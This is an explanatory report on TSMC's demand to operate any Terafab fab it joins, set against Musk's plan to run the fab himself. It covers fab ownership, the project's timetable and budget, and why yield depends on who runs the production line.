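# TSMC's condition that it must run any Terafab fab it joins

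## What is Terafab, and what does it mean to run a fab?

Terafab is a chip-making complex that Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, SpaceX, and his carmaker, Tesla, plan to build in Texas. Neither company has run a fab, which is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a project that the two companies would run jointly, starting with a smaller fab in Austin (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, confirmed that it was in talks about the project. *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (Zhang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said TSMC would have to run the fab, eight days after Musk had said that his own companies would.

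### Foundries and companies that make their own chips

In the chip industry's early decades, companies that sold chips usually made them too. Micron still makes the memory chips it sells, and Intel makes many of its own processors. TSMC, founded in 1987, is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by its customers, and it sells no chips of its own design. Nvidia, whose processors train and run most large AI models, owns no fabs and depends on TSMC to make its processors. Tesla also designs chips for its cars and pays other companies to make them. Samsung makes and sells its own chips and also makes chips that other companies design.

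TSMC first gives the customer a design kit, a set of rules and models for one node, or generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N3 or N2. The kit covers things like how close two wires can be and how fast a transistor will switch. The customer's engineers lay out the chip within those rules and send TSMC a file. TSMC turns the file into photomasks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip, and then takes wafers through a thousand or more steps of depositing, printing, etching and cleaning. This takes around three months at the leading edge, meaning the newest nodes in volume production. The customer pays mainly by the wafer. It doesn't need to know which gases, temperatures and timings TSMC used to make the chip, and TSMC doesn't disclose them.

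Many customers, including direct competitors, share the same fabs, and TSMC decides how quickly to add capacity for all of them. Electrek reported that Musk thanked Samsung, TSMC and Micron as existing suppliers, then complained that "there's a maximum rate at which they're comfortable expanding". He wants a captive supply instead, meaning chips from a fab that its owner controls and that serves its owner's needs.

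### Five things a company can hold in a fab

"Owning a fab" can mean several things, because one company may hold all the parts of a fab or several may divide them.

The most tangible part of a fab is the land and the shell, which is the building with its cleanroom and utilities before the production tools go in. A shell needs a great deal of power and very pure water, but its owner does not need to know anything about transistors. TSMC rents the land under most of its Taiwanese fabs from government science parks.

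The tools are the machines that print, etch, coat and inspect the wafers, and in an advanced fab they cost more than everything else. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest layers. A company with enough money can buy the tools, subject to export rules and long queues, but they don't come with instructions for making any particular chip.

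Those instructions are the process recipe, the full sequence of steps and tool settings that turns a blank wafer into chips. A chipmaker spends years developing one for each node. Because the recipe is knowledge rather than equipment, its owner can license it to another company or keep it secret.

This dispute is about the daily operation of a fab. Operating control is the right to decide how a fab is run, which covers its staff, tools, recipes, schedule and access. The operator chooses when to stop a machine for repair, whose wafers go first, who may enter the building, and what to change when yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) falls.

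Finally, a company can secure a fab's output without owning any part of the factory by signing an offtake agreement, a contract to buy a set share or quantity of the chips the fab makes. A large enough agreement can cover the fab's entire output.

Most of these are easy to split between companies. A landlord can lease an empty building to a chipmaker, a lender can own the tools, and a customer can reserve the wafers. The recipe and daily operation are harder to separate, because operating the line means carrying out the recipe. If the recipe's owner lets another company operate the line, that company's staff will learn at least part of the recipe. An operator that uses its own recipe in someone else's building reveals much less.

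### What Musk's companies plan to build

The large fab will be in Grimes County, on a site surrounding the Gibbons Creek Reservoir. The county is about 40 miles northwest of downtown Houston, according to FOX 4's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott announced the project on 6 August 2026. The release from the Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), lists a first phase of more than $16.8 billion, 3,000 jobs and a $30 million state grant. The planned floor space is 100 million square feet, or about 3.6 square miles.

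Musk intends to make logic chips, which do the calculating, and memory chips, which hold the data, on this campus, and to use advanced packaging there to join them into one working unit. The industry usually spreads this work over several companies and countries. Musk argues that combining it would make development faster. In Built In's *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* he describes a loop in which engineers make a chip, test it, correct the photomasks and repeat the process without leaving the building. His argument assumes considerable control over the production line, since somebody has to agree to interrupt production for the next experiment.

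The chips are for Musk's own businesses. One type would go into Tesla's cars and its Optimus humanoid robots, and another into satellites that would serve as data centres. *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Terafab would supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, the AI company that SpaceX absorbed in February 2026.

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX gives three aims for Terafab: relieving possible chip shortages, improving the performance of its computing hardware, and perhaps lowering the hardware's cost. The long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, measured by the electric power it draws. SpaceX puts its two existing groups of AI data centres, among the largest in the world, at about one gigawatt together, so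 Terafab at full size would produce about a thousand times that amount every year. Musk puts the world's present output at 20 gigawatts a year, or 2% of what he expects his companies to need.

The wafer target is just as far from present practice. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that 700,000 of the million wafers would be for memory, which would rival Samsung's entire estimated output of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. TSMC mainly makes logic chips. A campus like this would contain several fabs, which could have different operators.

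Terafab's reported budget varies between documents. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a study of the public filings by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, traces the figure from about $20 billion in March 2026 to $25 billion in April. In May, SpaceX's application to Grimes County put it at $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion for the whole project. Strategic Partnerships, which publishes a newsletter on Texas government, attributes the $55 billion to the first of four phases, but three months later the governor gave a figure of $16.8 billion for a "first phase". The likeliest explanation is that the governor's office was counting a smaller opening stage, but SpaceX has not publicly reconciled the figures. Even $119 billion is less than half of the $265 billion that TSMC plans to invest in Arizona.

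### What is committed

Very little of this is binding. SpaceX told investors that it had agreed with Tesla on a "general framework" for Terafab. The two companies had not determined any specific projects, timetables, milestones or spending, which they would have to negotiate separately. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) also quotes SpaceX as saying that the partners have not settled financial terms, intellectual property rights or how long the collaboration will last. Tesla may leave, and so may Intel, which joined in April 2026 to contribute manufacturing expertise. SpaceX also expects to keep buying much of its computing hardware from outside suppliers, according to a risk warning that Tom's Hardware quotes.

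Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, but he cannot set the terms between them alone. The companies have different shareholders, and on a Tesla earnings call in spring 2026 he said that both boards must approve any dealings between them, after a review by independent directors. In the extracts of the call that Semicon Alpha published, he also said that, provisionally, Tesla would build a research fab and SpaceX would build the first part of the large fab.

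SpaceX's firmest commitment is to Grimes County. The county's commissioners voted 4–1 on 3 June 2026 to approve a tax abatement, as Texas Border Business' *SpaceX's Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas* reported, and SpaceX's finance chief signed the agreement later that month. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the agreement requires SpaceX to invest at least $5 billion by the end of 2030, though $4.5 billion would satisfy the contract, and to create 1,800 jobs by the end of 2035. SpaceX may withdraw at any time on 30 days' notice, but it would then have to repay up to three years of waived taxes, a sum that starts near zero and grows as the buildings go up. The $4.5 billion that would satisfy the contract is less than 4% of the $119 billion.

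The table sets Musk's plan, as it stood before any deal with TSMC, beside two ordinary cases.

| | TSMC fab in Taiwan making Nvidia's chips | Micron fab making its own memory | Terafab on Musk's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and shell | TSMC, mostly on rented ground | Micron | SpaceX |
| Tools | TSMC | Micron | SpaceX and Tesla, shares not settled |
| Process recipe | TSMC | Micron | No signed licence; Musk has named Intel's 14A node |
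| Daily operation | TSMC | Micron | SpaceX and Tesla |
| Claim on output | Nvidia, by contract | Micron, for sale to its customers | SpaceX and Tesla |

The Terafab column includes both what the project already has and what it plans to have. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the record, by July 2026 Musk's side had the land, the water, a plan for on-site power, the tax agreements and its own chip designers. It still lacked the tools, a process recipe and people with experience running a fab. An established chipmaker has all three, which is a large part of why an outside partner matters to the project.

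### The timetable

Tesla began building the research fab, the smaller of the Terafab sites, in April 2026 on the north campus of its Texas car factory, near Austin, according to *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作，运营权成谈判焦点* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The exact start is a little uncertain because, in an earnings call from about the same time, Musk said that Tesla had finished the plans and would start construction "this year", according to the transcript Equibles published. By the next quarter's call, he was reporting equipment orders for the Austin fab, according to AllMind AI's transcript.

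Musk said on a SpaceX conference call on 20 October 2026 that the research fab should produce a working test chip in May or June 2027, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Маск планує запустити серійне виробництво чипів Terafab у 2028 році* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The chip will carry SRAM, a type of memory built from one small circuit repeated millions of times. Engineers like SRAM for test chips because a failed cell shows them where on the wafer the process went wrong. A working SRAM chip would show that Tesla has a working process, but not that anyone can run it on tens of thousands of wafers a month at a commercially viable yield.

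Volume production is to follow in the second half of 2028. *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (Cherney, 2026) gives the third quarter as the target, while InternetUA gives the third or fourth. Musk himself called the schedule "very aggressive" and allowed a wide margin of error. His caution seems right, because building an advanced logic fab in the United States can take three years or more and he was allowing about two. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk did not answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries.

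SpaceX's tax filings offer a check on these dates because they estimate the value of taxable property on the Grimes County site each year. Cape Fear Advisors extracted estimates of $40 million for 2026, $176 million for 2027, $4.2 billion for 2028 and $10.7 billion for 2029. Texas normally values property as of 1 January, which would make $10.7 billion the site's value at the very end of 2028, when volume production is supposed to be under way. That would be enough for a first production line, but not for anything near a terawatt. If the figures are year-end values instead, the site would hold only $4.2 billion of plant at that point, far too little for a large leading-edge fab. The three later phases reach their peak values in 2032, 2035 and 2037.

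## What did Wei and Musk say, and what did they leave open?

TSMC showed little public enthusiasm for Terafab for most of 2026. At its annual shareholder meeting on 4 June, Wei only wished the project "good luck", as KrASIA's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* reported. He thought Musk would need a long time to build advanced fabs from scratch, and he said TSMC did not fear competition from Intel, Samsung or anyone else. He was talking about Terafab as a future rival, probably a distant one, but by October he was describing it as a customer's fab that TSMC might use.

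### Two weeks in October

The technology journalist Tim Culpan reported on 3 October that TSMC might help to run Terafab. Musk replied that these were "just discussions". He thereby confirmed the talks and played down their progress, but did not rule out TSMC helping to run the fab. Two days later, Times of Oman's *TSMC in talks with Musk over potential role in Texas Terafab* (2026) also described the talks as at an early stage.

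On 7 October, as some observers speculated that TSMC would own and operate Terafab, Musk took a much firmer line, writing on X that "we will build and run the fab". He added that TSMC could sublease part of the facility if it wanted to, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*, a South Korean news report that draws on Reuters. Musk probably meant that TSMC could rent some space, since strictly only a tenant can sublease.

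Musk may have had only a tenancy in mind all along, in which case the posts of 3 and 7 October are consistent. Or he may have been stating an opening position in public while his staff discussed something broader in private. His remarks over the next few days fit the firmer position. On 10 October he told a Tesla fan gathering by video that Terafab would modify its machines and build some of its own, which assumes that his engineers control the production line.

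Wei gave TSMC's position on its third-quarter earnings call on 15 October. His prepared remarks covered new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan but not Terafab, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. He brought up Terafab while answering analysts' questions. He said TSMC was "talking to one of our customers who is trying to build a fab", which he then named as Terafab, and was looking into whether it could use that capacity. When an analyst followed up on ownership, Wei said that the two sides were still in discussion and that "either way it would be possible", but that the fab "must be run by TSMC". The English quotations are from Duprey (2026), *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab*.

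Chen (2026), in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*, called this the first public acknowledgment of talks between the two sides. It was TSMC's first, but Musk had acknowledged the talks twelve days earlier. DigiTimes, the Taiwanese newspaper on the electronics supply chain that published the article, described control of the fab as "non-negotiable" in the headline. Wei did not use that word in the published answers. He also did not mention Musk's post, though he almost certainly knew about it, since it had been in the news for a week.

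### The wording of Wei's condition

TSMC holds its earnings calls in English and streams them live, but the published versions of Wei's condition differ slightly. Duprey quotes him as saying "must be run by TSMC", while other English accounts have "has to be run by TSMC". The difference doesn't affect the dispute. "Must" has somewhat better support, since Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* also uses it in a paraphrase. The verbs in the Chinese and Korean reports could translate either phrase. In 张's version TSMC must operate the fab, and in 박's TSMC must run it directly, whatever form the cooperation takes.

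The looser paraphrases matter more. According to the summary at the top of 张's article, Wei insisted that TSMC "lead" any cooperation on a fab. A company could lead a project by holding most of the shares or choosing the technology while somebody else ran the line. The quotation further down uses the ordinary Chinese word for operating a business, which is much closer to the other accounts. The summary also says TSMC is interested in Terafab's "idle" capacity, but that word does not appear in the quoted answer, and Terafab has no idle capacity because nobody has built it yet.

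Both 박 and 张 report that Wei left open whether TSMC would own the facility. One published version garbles his answer, but the better accounts agree, and "either way" makes sense as a reply to an analyst who had asked about ownership. Wei was therefore prepared, at least in principle, to consider having TSMC run someone else's fab. This is notable because TSMC ordinarily owns the tools and buildings it operates.

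The accounts disagree about what the analyst asked. According to Duprey, the question was only about ownership, which would mean that Wei brought up operation himself. In 张's version, the analyst asked whether TSMC would own and operate "these fabs", so Wei was answering the second half of the question. If he volunteered the condition, it would look more like a message he had planned to deliver. But even in 张's version, he could have said that operation was still under discussion, as he had just said of ownership. His choice to treat the two differently is the best evidence that he meant the condition seriously.

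Wei gave no reason for the condition in any of these accounts, but commentators quickly suggested some. 박 reports a view in the chip industry that if Musk works on tools and processes, as he wishes to, a chipmaker's know-how could pass to a future competitor, but notes that Wei had not mentioned this. Duprey connects the condition with TSMC's profit margins. That connection is Duprey's own, because the margin forecast it relies on came from the finance chief's prepared remarks about the cost of TSMC's overseas fabs, before anyone had asked about Terafab. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who heard the whole call as an increasingly open assertion of bargaining power.

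Duprey also quotes Wei as saying on the call that TSMC had "no intention to leave food on the table for others". In 张's transcript, the line comes at the end of Wei's prepared remarks, after a list of ways TSMC was getting more wafers out of its existing fabs and building new ones, so it reads as a comment on TSMC's capacity rather than on Musk. It helps explain why TSMC would be interested in somebody else's fab, but has no bearing on who should run one.

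### TSMC's own Texas site

Wei made another announcement about Texas on the same call, and some reports conflated the two. He said TSMC had begun looking for places to expand in the United States outside Arizona and had sent teams to evaluate Texas as one option. Most of TSMC's large customers were in the United States, he explained, and were asking for more capacity there. According to 张, Wei had not publicly confirmed a search beyond Arizona before.

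The site search was for fabs that TSMC would build for its customers in general, while the Terafab talks were about a fab that one customer was trying to build. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) lists the two separately in its headline. Duprey introduces Wei's condition as a demand about "a Texas plant", which could mean either. The analyst's question about "these fabs", in 张's version, could also cover both. The ambiguity makes little practical difference, because TSMC would run a fab on its own site anyway. The condition matters only where somebody else might expect to run the fab, and in Texas that means Terafab.

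Downing (2026) reports in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* that by late November the site search had led TSMC to file for a campus with local tax breaks in Brazos County, next to the county where SpaceX plans Terafab. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion, and TSMC has budgeted most of that for 2030. The plan includes a photomask shop inside the fab.

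This filing is weak evidence that the Terafab talks had failed. TSMC was already evaluating Texas when Wei described the talks, and he presented the two efforts as running side by side. Production in Brazos County would begin about three years after Musk's target for Terafab, so TSMC could have a use for both. The filing shows that TSMC's expansion in Texas does not depend on Musk, but it does not commit TSMC to building anything, since companies often apply for tax breaks before they make a final decision.

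### How much of Terafab the condition covers

Wei spoke of "a fab", and Musk of "the fab". Terafab would include several, and neither man said which he meant.

Wei's condition probably means that TSMC must run the capacity it uses at Terafab, not the whole campus. TSMC makes logic chips, so it would have little reason to insist on running the memory lines. Wei also introduced the subject by saying that TSMC was considering whether it could use capacity at Terafab, and a condition attached to that idea most naturally covers the capacity TSMC uses. Tom's Hardware reads the condition in much the same way, as a requirement for TSMC to take part. However, a single sentence from an earnings call is weak evidence, and Wei may not have had the layout of the campus in mind.

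If the narrow reading is right, the two men disagree about less than the headlines suggested. TSMC could in principle rent a section or a building at Terafab and run every line on which it made chips, without outside interference, while Musk's companies ran the rest of the site. Industrial tenants usually run their own equipment. It is unclear whether TSMC would accept such close neighbours, or whether Musk would be satisfied with running the parts TSMC did not want.

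Wei and Musk may also have meant different things when one spoke of using capacity and the other of renting space. Chipmakers usually measure capacity in wafers per month, which requires installed tools as well as a building. If Wei meant capacity in that sense, he may have been thinking of a fab that SpaceX and Tesla had already equipped, or at least paid to equip. Musk's sublease sounds more like floor space that TSMC would fill with its own tools. Neither man said who would provide the tools, a large question given their cost alone.

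Who gets the chips may prove just as hard to settle. Wei did not say whose chips TSMC would make with Terafab's capacity. TSMC might make them for Tesla and SpaceX, which would be its ordinary work apart from the unusual fab. It might also want the space for other customers, since it is short of capacity for all of them. Making Nvidia's processors there, for example, would conflict with Musk's plan to supply only his own companies, whoever ran the fab.

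TSMC's counterpart is uncertain because Wei referred only to "one of our customers." Duprey thinks Wei meant SpaceX, but Tesla is also a partner in the project.

The table gives the positions that the two men had taken in public by 15 October.

| Matter | Wei | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the fab | TSMC | His companies |
| Who owns the fab | Open: TSMC or another owner | SpaceX to own the campus, under the existing plan |
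| TSMC's part | Possibly using the fab's capacity | At most, renting part of the facility |
| Which buildings | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who pays for the tools TSMC would use | Not specified | Not specified |
| Whose process recipe | Not specified | Has named Intel's 14A for Terafab |
| Who receives the chips | Not specified | Tesla, SpaceX and xAI |

### Since Wei's answers

Musk had an early chance to respond on SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call on 20 October, five days after Wei set his condition. His opening remarks, published in Chinese in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), covered rockets, satellites and data centres but did not mention Terafab or TSMC. Elsewhere on the call he set out his production schedule for Terafab, still presenting it as a project with its own timetable.

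In the opening remarks, Musk said that power, cooling and infrastructure were holding back his AI data centres more than chips were. On the previous quarter's call, Duprey reports, he had complained that SpaceX would receive only a very small percentage of Nvidia's processors in 2027. If he had become less worried about chips, he had less reason to give way to TSMC quickly. But he was talking mostly about computers that SpaceX would install by the end of 2027, before Terafab could supply chips in volume, and his long-term plans need far more chips than anyone now makes.

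Musk also said SpaceX and Tesla had set up committees to discuss a merger. He saw many advantages but said a merger was not certain and would need shareholder support. It would give TSMC one company to negotiate with, and Musk's "we" would refer to a single set of shareholders.

According to 东方财富网's *特斯拉财报会* (2026), Musk said on Tesla's call the next day that Terafab was one of the company's main sources of medium- and long-term growth, alongside its robotaxis and Optimus robots. His statement is evidence that he still wanted the project, but it would hold whichever company ran the fab. Intel, which Musk had already recruited as a partner, had not withdrawn. 박 reports that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that the collaboration would continue.

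In early November, DigiTimes published the first report of a change in Musk's position. He was retreating from his hard line, and TSMC might build and run Terafab after all, according to a German summary of the story, *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026). New talks would reportedly cover joint investment and packaging as well as operation. If the report is accurate, Musk had begun to reconsider both building and running the fab within a month of writing "we will build and run the fab."

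This report warrants caution. DigiTimes attributed it to people in the supply chain, who may know a good deal about TSMC's plans for tools and construction but are less likely to know what Musk has decided. They may also have an interest in the outcome, because a TSMC fab would probably buy from TSMC's usual suppliers. The report is also about what might happen. The Chinese portal 凤凰网 gave its own report a more cautious headline, which said that Musk intends to reopen talks and that they will focus on the right to operate the fab. Musk could be willing to negotiate over that right without being willing to give it up.

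Neither company appears to have announced an agreement by late November, and Musk does not seem to have publicly withdrawn his 7 October post. Wei's answers remain TSMC's fullest public account of its terms. The November report makes it more likely that Musk would accept TSMC running at least part of Terafab, but a statement from him or SpaceX would be much stronger evidence.

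## Why does it matter who runs the production line?

One possible technical reason for Wei's condition is that a TSMC process may yield well only when TSMC runs it. If so, TSMC would want to run the fab even if it trusted Musk's companies completely with its know-how. Two fabs with the same recipe and tools can get quite different yields, so even a competent company with both might not match TSMC's results.

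### How a small drift ruins a chip

Engineers build a chip in layers, and most layers go through roughly the same cycle, which the wafer repeats dozens of times. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a film that may be only a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film. An etching tool then uses electrically charged gas to cut away the film wherever the coating leaves it exposed, and a cleaning tool washes off the remaining coating and any loose particles. Measuring tools check the thickness of the film, the width of the lines and their alignment with the layer below.

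Measuring takes time, so a fab checks only some of its wafers, and only some points on each, and small errors get through. Suppose residue inside one deposition chamber makes its film 2% too thick near the edge of the wafer. The film is still within its limits, so the wafer moves on. The etching tool then doesn't cut all the way through the film at the edge, and it leaves a trace of insulating material at the bottom of some holes. When another tool fills those holes with metal, the connection is poor. Nobody notices until the electrical tests at the end, perhaps two months later. If the fab starts 30,000 wafers a month and divides this step among ten chambers, about 6,000 wafers will have gone through the bad one by then.

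The people running the line also affect yield in ways that a recipe doesn't fully control. A freshly cleaned surface begins to react with the air, so the next step may have to start within a few hours, and the operator's scheduling determines whether it does. An operator under pressure to ship wafers can delay cleaning a chamber by a day. These decisions still matter once the process is mature. KLA (2018), which sells inspection machines to fabs, explains that by then engineers have removed almost all systematic causes of failure, and most remaining losses come from random defects that the tools or the environment introduce.

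### The arithmetic of defects

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random. If D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre, and A is the area of a chip, then the average chip has A × D defects. The yield is the share of chips that have none:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The table gives the result for two chip sizes and two defect densities. The inputs are illustrative and do not describe any particular fab.

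| Chip area | Yield at D = 0.1 per cm² | Yield at D = 0.5 per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 61% |
| 8 cm² | 45% | 2% |

The biggest AI processors are about 8 cm², close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 65 of them. About 29 would work at the lower defect density, and only one at the higher. A company could tolerate the worse fab for a while if it made small chips, but not if it made the largest ones.

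Real defects tend to cluster, so several fall on the same chip and spare its neighbours. PCB007 Magazine (2024) lists models that allow for this, including the Seeds model, in which defects cluster across the wafer, and the Murphy model, in which they become denser towards the edge. The usual Murphy formula is Y = ((1 − exp(−A × D)) / (A × D))². For the large chip, it gives a yield of 6% instead of 2% at the higher defect density, and 47% instead of 45% at the lower. Designers can also include spare circuits, so that the company can switch off a faulty section and still sell the chip. Even so, large chips remain far more sensitive than small ones to a difference in defect density between two operators.

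### How engineers raise yield

As much as 90% of a new process's early output may fail, but with experience the failure rate can fall below 10%, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), an economic study of memory chips. *Yield Enhancement* (2003), part of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a planning document for the chip industry, defines the work in between as raising a node's yield from its research level to its mature level. This definition assumes that a working baseline process already exists, and Tesla's planned test chip would at best establish one.

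Most of the work is finding out why chips fail. Engineers map the failed chips on each wafer and look for patterns. A ring of failures near the edge points to uneven deposition or etching, while a straight line of them suggests that a robot arm scratched the wafer. Engineers then compare the routes that good and bad wafers took through the fab. If most of the bad ones passed through the same chamber, they open it, make a change, and run some wafers with the change and some without. More wafers give them more evidence, which is one reason yield tends to rise with volume.

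Engineers also have to match the tools. Two machines of the same model, with the same settings, will etch at slightly different rates, and a wafer may go through either. The engineers adjust each machine until the results agree, even if the settings then differ. Once the whole sequence works, they freeze it, because a change that improves one step can spoil another. After that, anyone who wants to change a setting needs evidence and permission.

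*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes a maker of logic chips under the pseudonym "Multiplex Electronics". The company used the same equipment, materials and control systems at every site that ran a given process, a policy that took about six years to put in place. When a process moved from the fab that had developed it to a larger one, the receiving fab could apply for a waiver to make changes, but it needed compelling data to alter a recipe and could hardly ever change a tool. If the two fabs could not agree, a committee at head office decided.

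Intel has a similar policy, which it calls "copy exactly". The National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) records a workshop at which the economist David Mowery said that Intel copied even the lengths of pipes and the positions of machines from one fab to the next. He explained that the company copied every detail because it did not fully understand which ones mattered. Chipmakers now have better models and far more data, but they also work with many more steps and much smaller tolerances.

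### Written instructions and experience

Much of this knowledge does exist on paper or in software. At Multiplex, the development team compiled a large binder with all the specifications of a new process, including a section on failure patterns to help engineers at the next fab find faults. The two fabs also agreed on detailed maintenance procedures. Modern fabs also use software that corrects tool settings between batches, based on measurements of earlier wafers. A company that received a TSMC recipe without that software would have only part of the process.

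Even with the binder, Multiplex brought staff from the receiving fab to the development site for six months to a year to help raise production there before doing the same at home. It probably would not have paid for this if the binder had been enough. Those engineers learned things that are harder to write down, such as which of two plausible causes to check first, how a particular chamber behaves before it fails, and when to ignore an alarm. Appleyard and colleagues wrote that many process steps rested on "art and know-how rather than science", and that engineers could not easily reproduce them on different equipment or in another building.

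Some of that judgment has since moved into databases and control software, so a 1996 study probably overstates how much depends on individual engineers today. But the data and software generally belong to the company that runs the line, so the change doesn't make it much easier for another company to take over the line.

### How far learning travels

Economists have tried to measure how much of this learning stays inside the company that does it. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly figures from 1974 to 1992 for 32 companies that sold DRAM, covering seven generations of the chip. They had no cost data, so they used a standard model of competition to infer each company's costs from its market share and the market price. On average, costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled, so three doublings would roughly halve them. The rate varied by generation, from 10% to 27%.

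A company learned about three times as much from a chip it had made itself as from one a rival had made. This estimate counts a company's experience as its own past output plus about 0.3 of all other companies' output. It made no clear difference whether the rival was in the same country or abroad.

The three-to-one ratio supports the idea that experience stays largely with the company that gained it. But a company's rivals together typically produced more than three times as much as it did, so it gained more in total from their experience than from its own. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a newcomer would start with nearly a third of the industry's accumulated experience. That seems too high for SpaceX and Tesla, since the estimate comes from companies that were already making DRAM. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge had spread, although they suggest joint ventures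 and engineers changing jobs as possible routes. Their data on joint ventures were too imprecise to show whether partners learned more from each other than unconnected companies did.

Studies disagree on how much of a company's learning carries over from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found weak carry-over in only two of the seven generations they studied. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. He also found that companies learned mainly from their own production, but that learning across generations was pervasive. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chipmakers with experience of one generation were more likely to adopt the next, while experience with older technologies made no detectable difference. SpaceX and Tesla have no production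 experience with any generation, which leaves them more dependent on a partner's experience.

This evidence is about companies, but the dispute over Terafab is about a single fab, and Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants. They quote a 1988 study of Japanese chipmakers, which held that learning passes only partly between plants because yield depends on the conditions in each. They also quote an opposing view from IBM engineers, who wrote in 1982 that when either of the company's memory plants, in Germany and Vermont, found a way to raise yield, the other adopted it very quickly. The engineers were describing their own success, so their account is not neutral, but it does suggest that a company can move fixes between plants if it controls both plants and compares them closely.

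The best evidence on plants comes from Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998). They found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to where they develop it, and the company in effect loses that knowledge when the process moves. Fabs did better with new processes when the company had a dedicated development fab, placed it near the production fab and put the same equipment in both. Yield rose because engineers deliberately worked to improve it, not simply because the fab processed more wafers. Introducing a new process slowed improvement on existing ones because it took engineers away from them.

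Appleyard and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the same research, which tracked the defect densities of new processes at fabs in a University of California, Berkeley, study. Fabs that began with a high defect density found it very hard to catch up, particularly with the most advanced processes. In a related comparison of eight processes for making one generation of DRAM, the gaps between producers had narrowed after three years but not closed. Even after the researchers accounted for practices such as duplicating equipment, some companies did better than others for reasons the data did not capture.

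The research fits TSMC less well in one respect, because the practices that helped other chipmakers explained much less among makers of custom chips, many of which operated as foundries. Those foundries changed their processes often and in small steps, which made each transfer easier. But TSMC now makes much larger jumps between nodes, and its practice resembles what the research recommends. Wei told analysts on 16 April 2026 that TSMC gives priority to Taiwan when it raises production of its newest node because it needs "tight integration with R&D operations", according to TSMC's transcript, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

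### Is yield enough to explain the condition?

The evidence supports a moderate version of the technical explanation. A TSMC process would probably start with a lower yield under an operator that had never run a fab, and the gap could last for years at the leading edge. But another operator might eventually run the process well, since chipmakers learn from one another and a determined owner could hire experienced staff. Even if TSMC ran the fab itself, it would still face some losses, because Texas is a long way from its development fabs in Taiwan.

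TSMC might also protect its yield without full operating control. It could station a few hundred engineers at Terafab for the first two years and write a ban on unapproved changes into the contract. But somebody would still have to settle disagreements. When a chamber starts to drift, the process engineers may want to stop it while the owner wants to keep producing wafers. Multiplex could send such a dispute to its own head office, but TSMC and SpaceX have no common superior, and arbitration between companies takes far too long for a fab. This is a good practical reason to give one company the final say, and the company that developed the recipe is the natural choice.

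That choice depends on TSMC supplying the recipe, and Wei did not say whether it would. If the line ran Intel's 14A, TSMC would be as new to the process as anyone else outside Intel, so it would have a weak case for operating the fab on the grounds of yield. The technical explanation also leaves out the risk that a customer would learn TSMC's know-how, which could justify the condition even if Musk's staff were excellent operators.

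### Musk's plan to change the tools

Musk's approach to production is almost the opposite of "copy exactly". According to 박, Musk told the Tesla fan gathering on 10 October that Terafab would start with existing tools, modify them to handle more wafers, and build custom machines wherever a bottleneck appeared. He said the fabs he had visited at TSMC, Samsung and other chipmakers did not use custom equipment, whereas Tesla was excellent at making its own production machinery.

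There is a reasonable case for this. A fab can produce no faster than its slowest group of tools. If lithography handles 100 wafers an hour and everything else can handle 120, making the lithography machines 20% faster raises the whole fab's output by 20%, at a small fraction of the cost of another fab. Toolmakers design their machines to suit many customers, and a foundry needs flexible tools because it makes many products. Terafab would make a few kinds of chip for three related companies, so it could trade some flexibility for speed. Musk could also try out changes at the research fab in Austin, away from the main production lines, although Hatch and Mowery's results suggest that the research fab would help more if it were closer to Grimes County.

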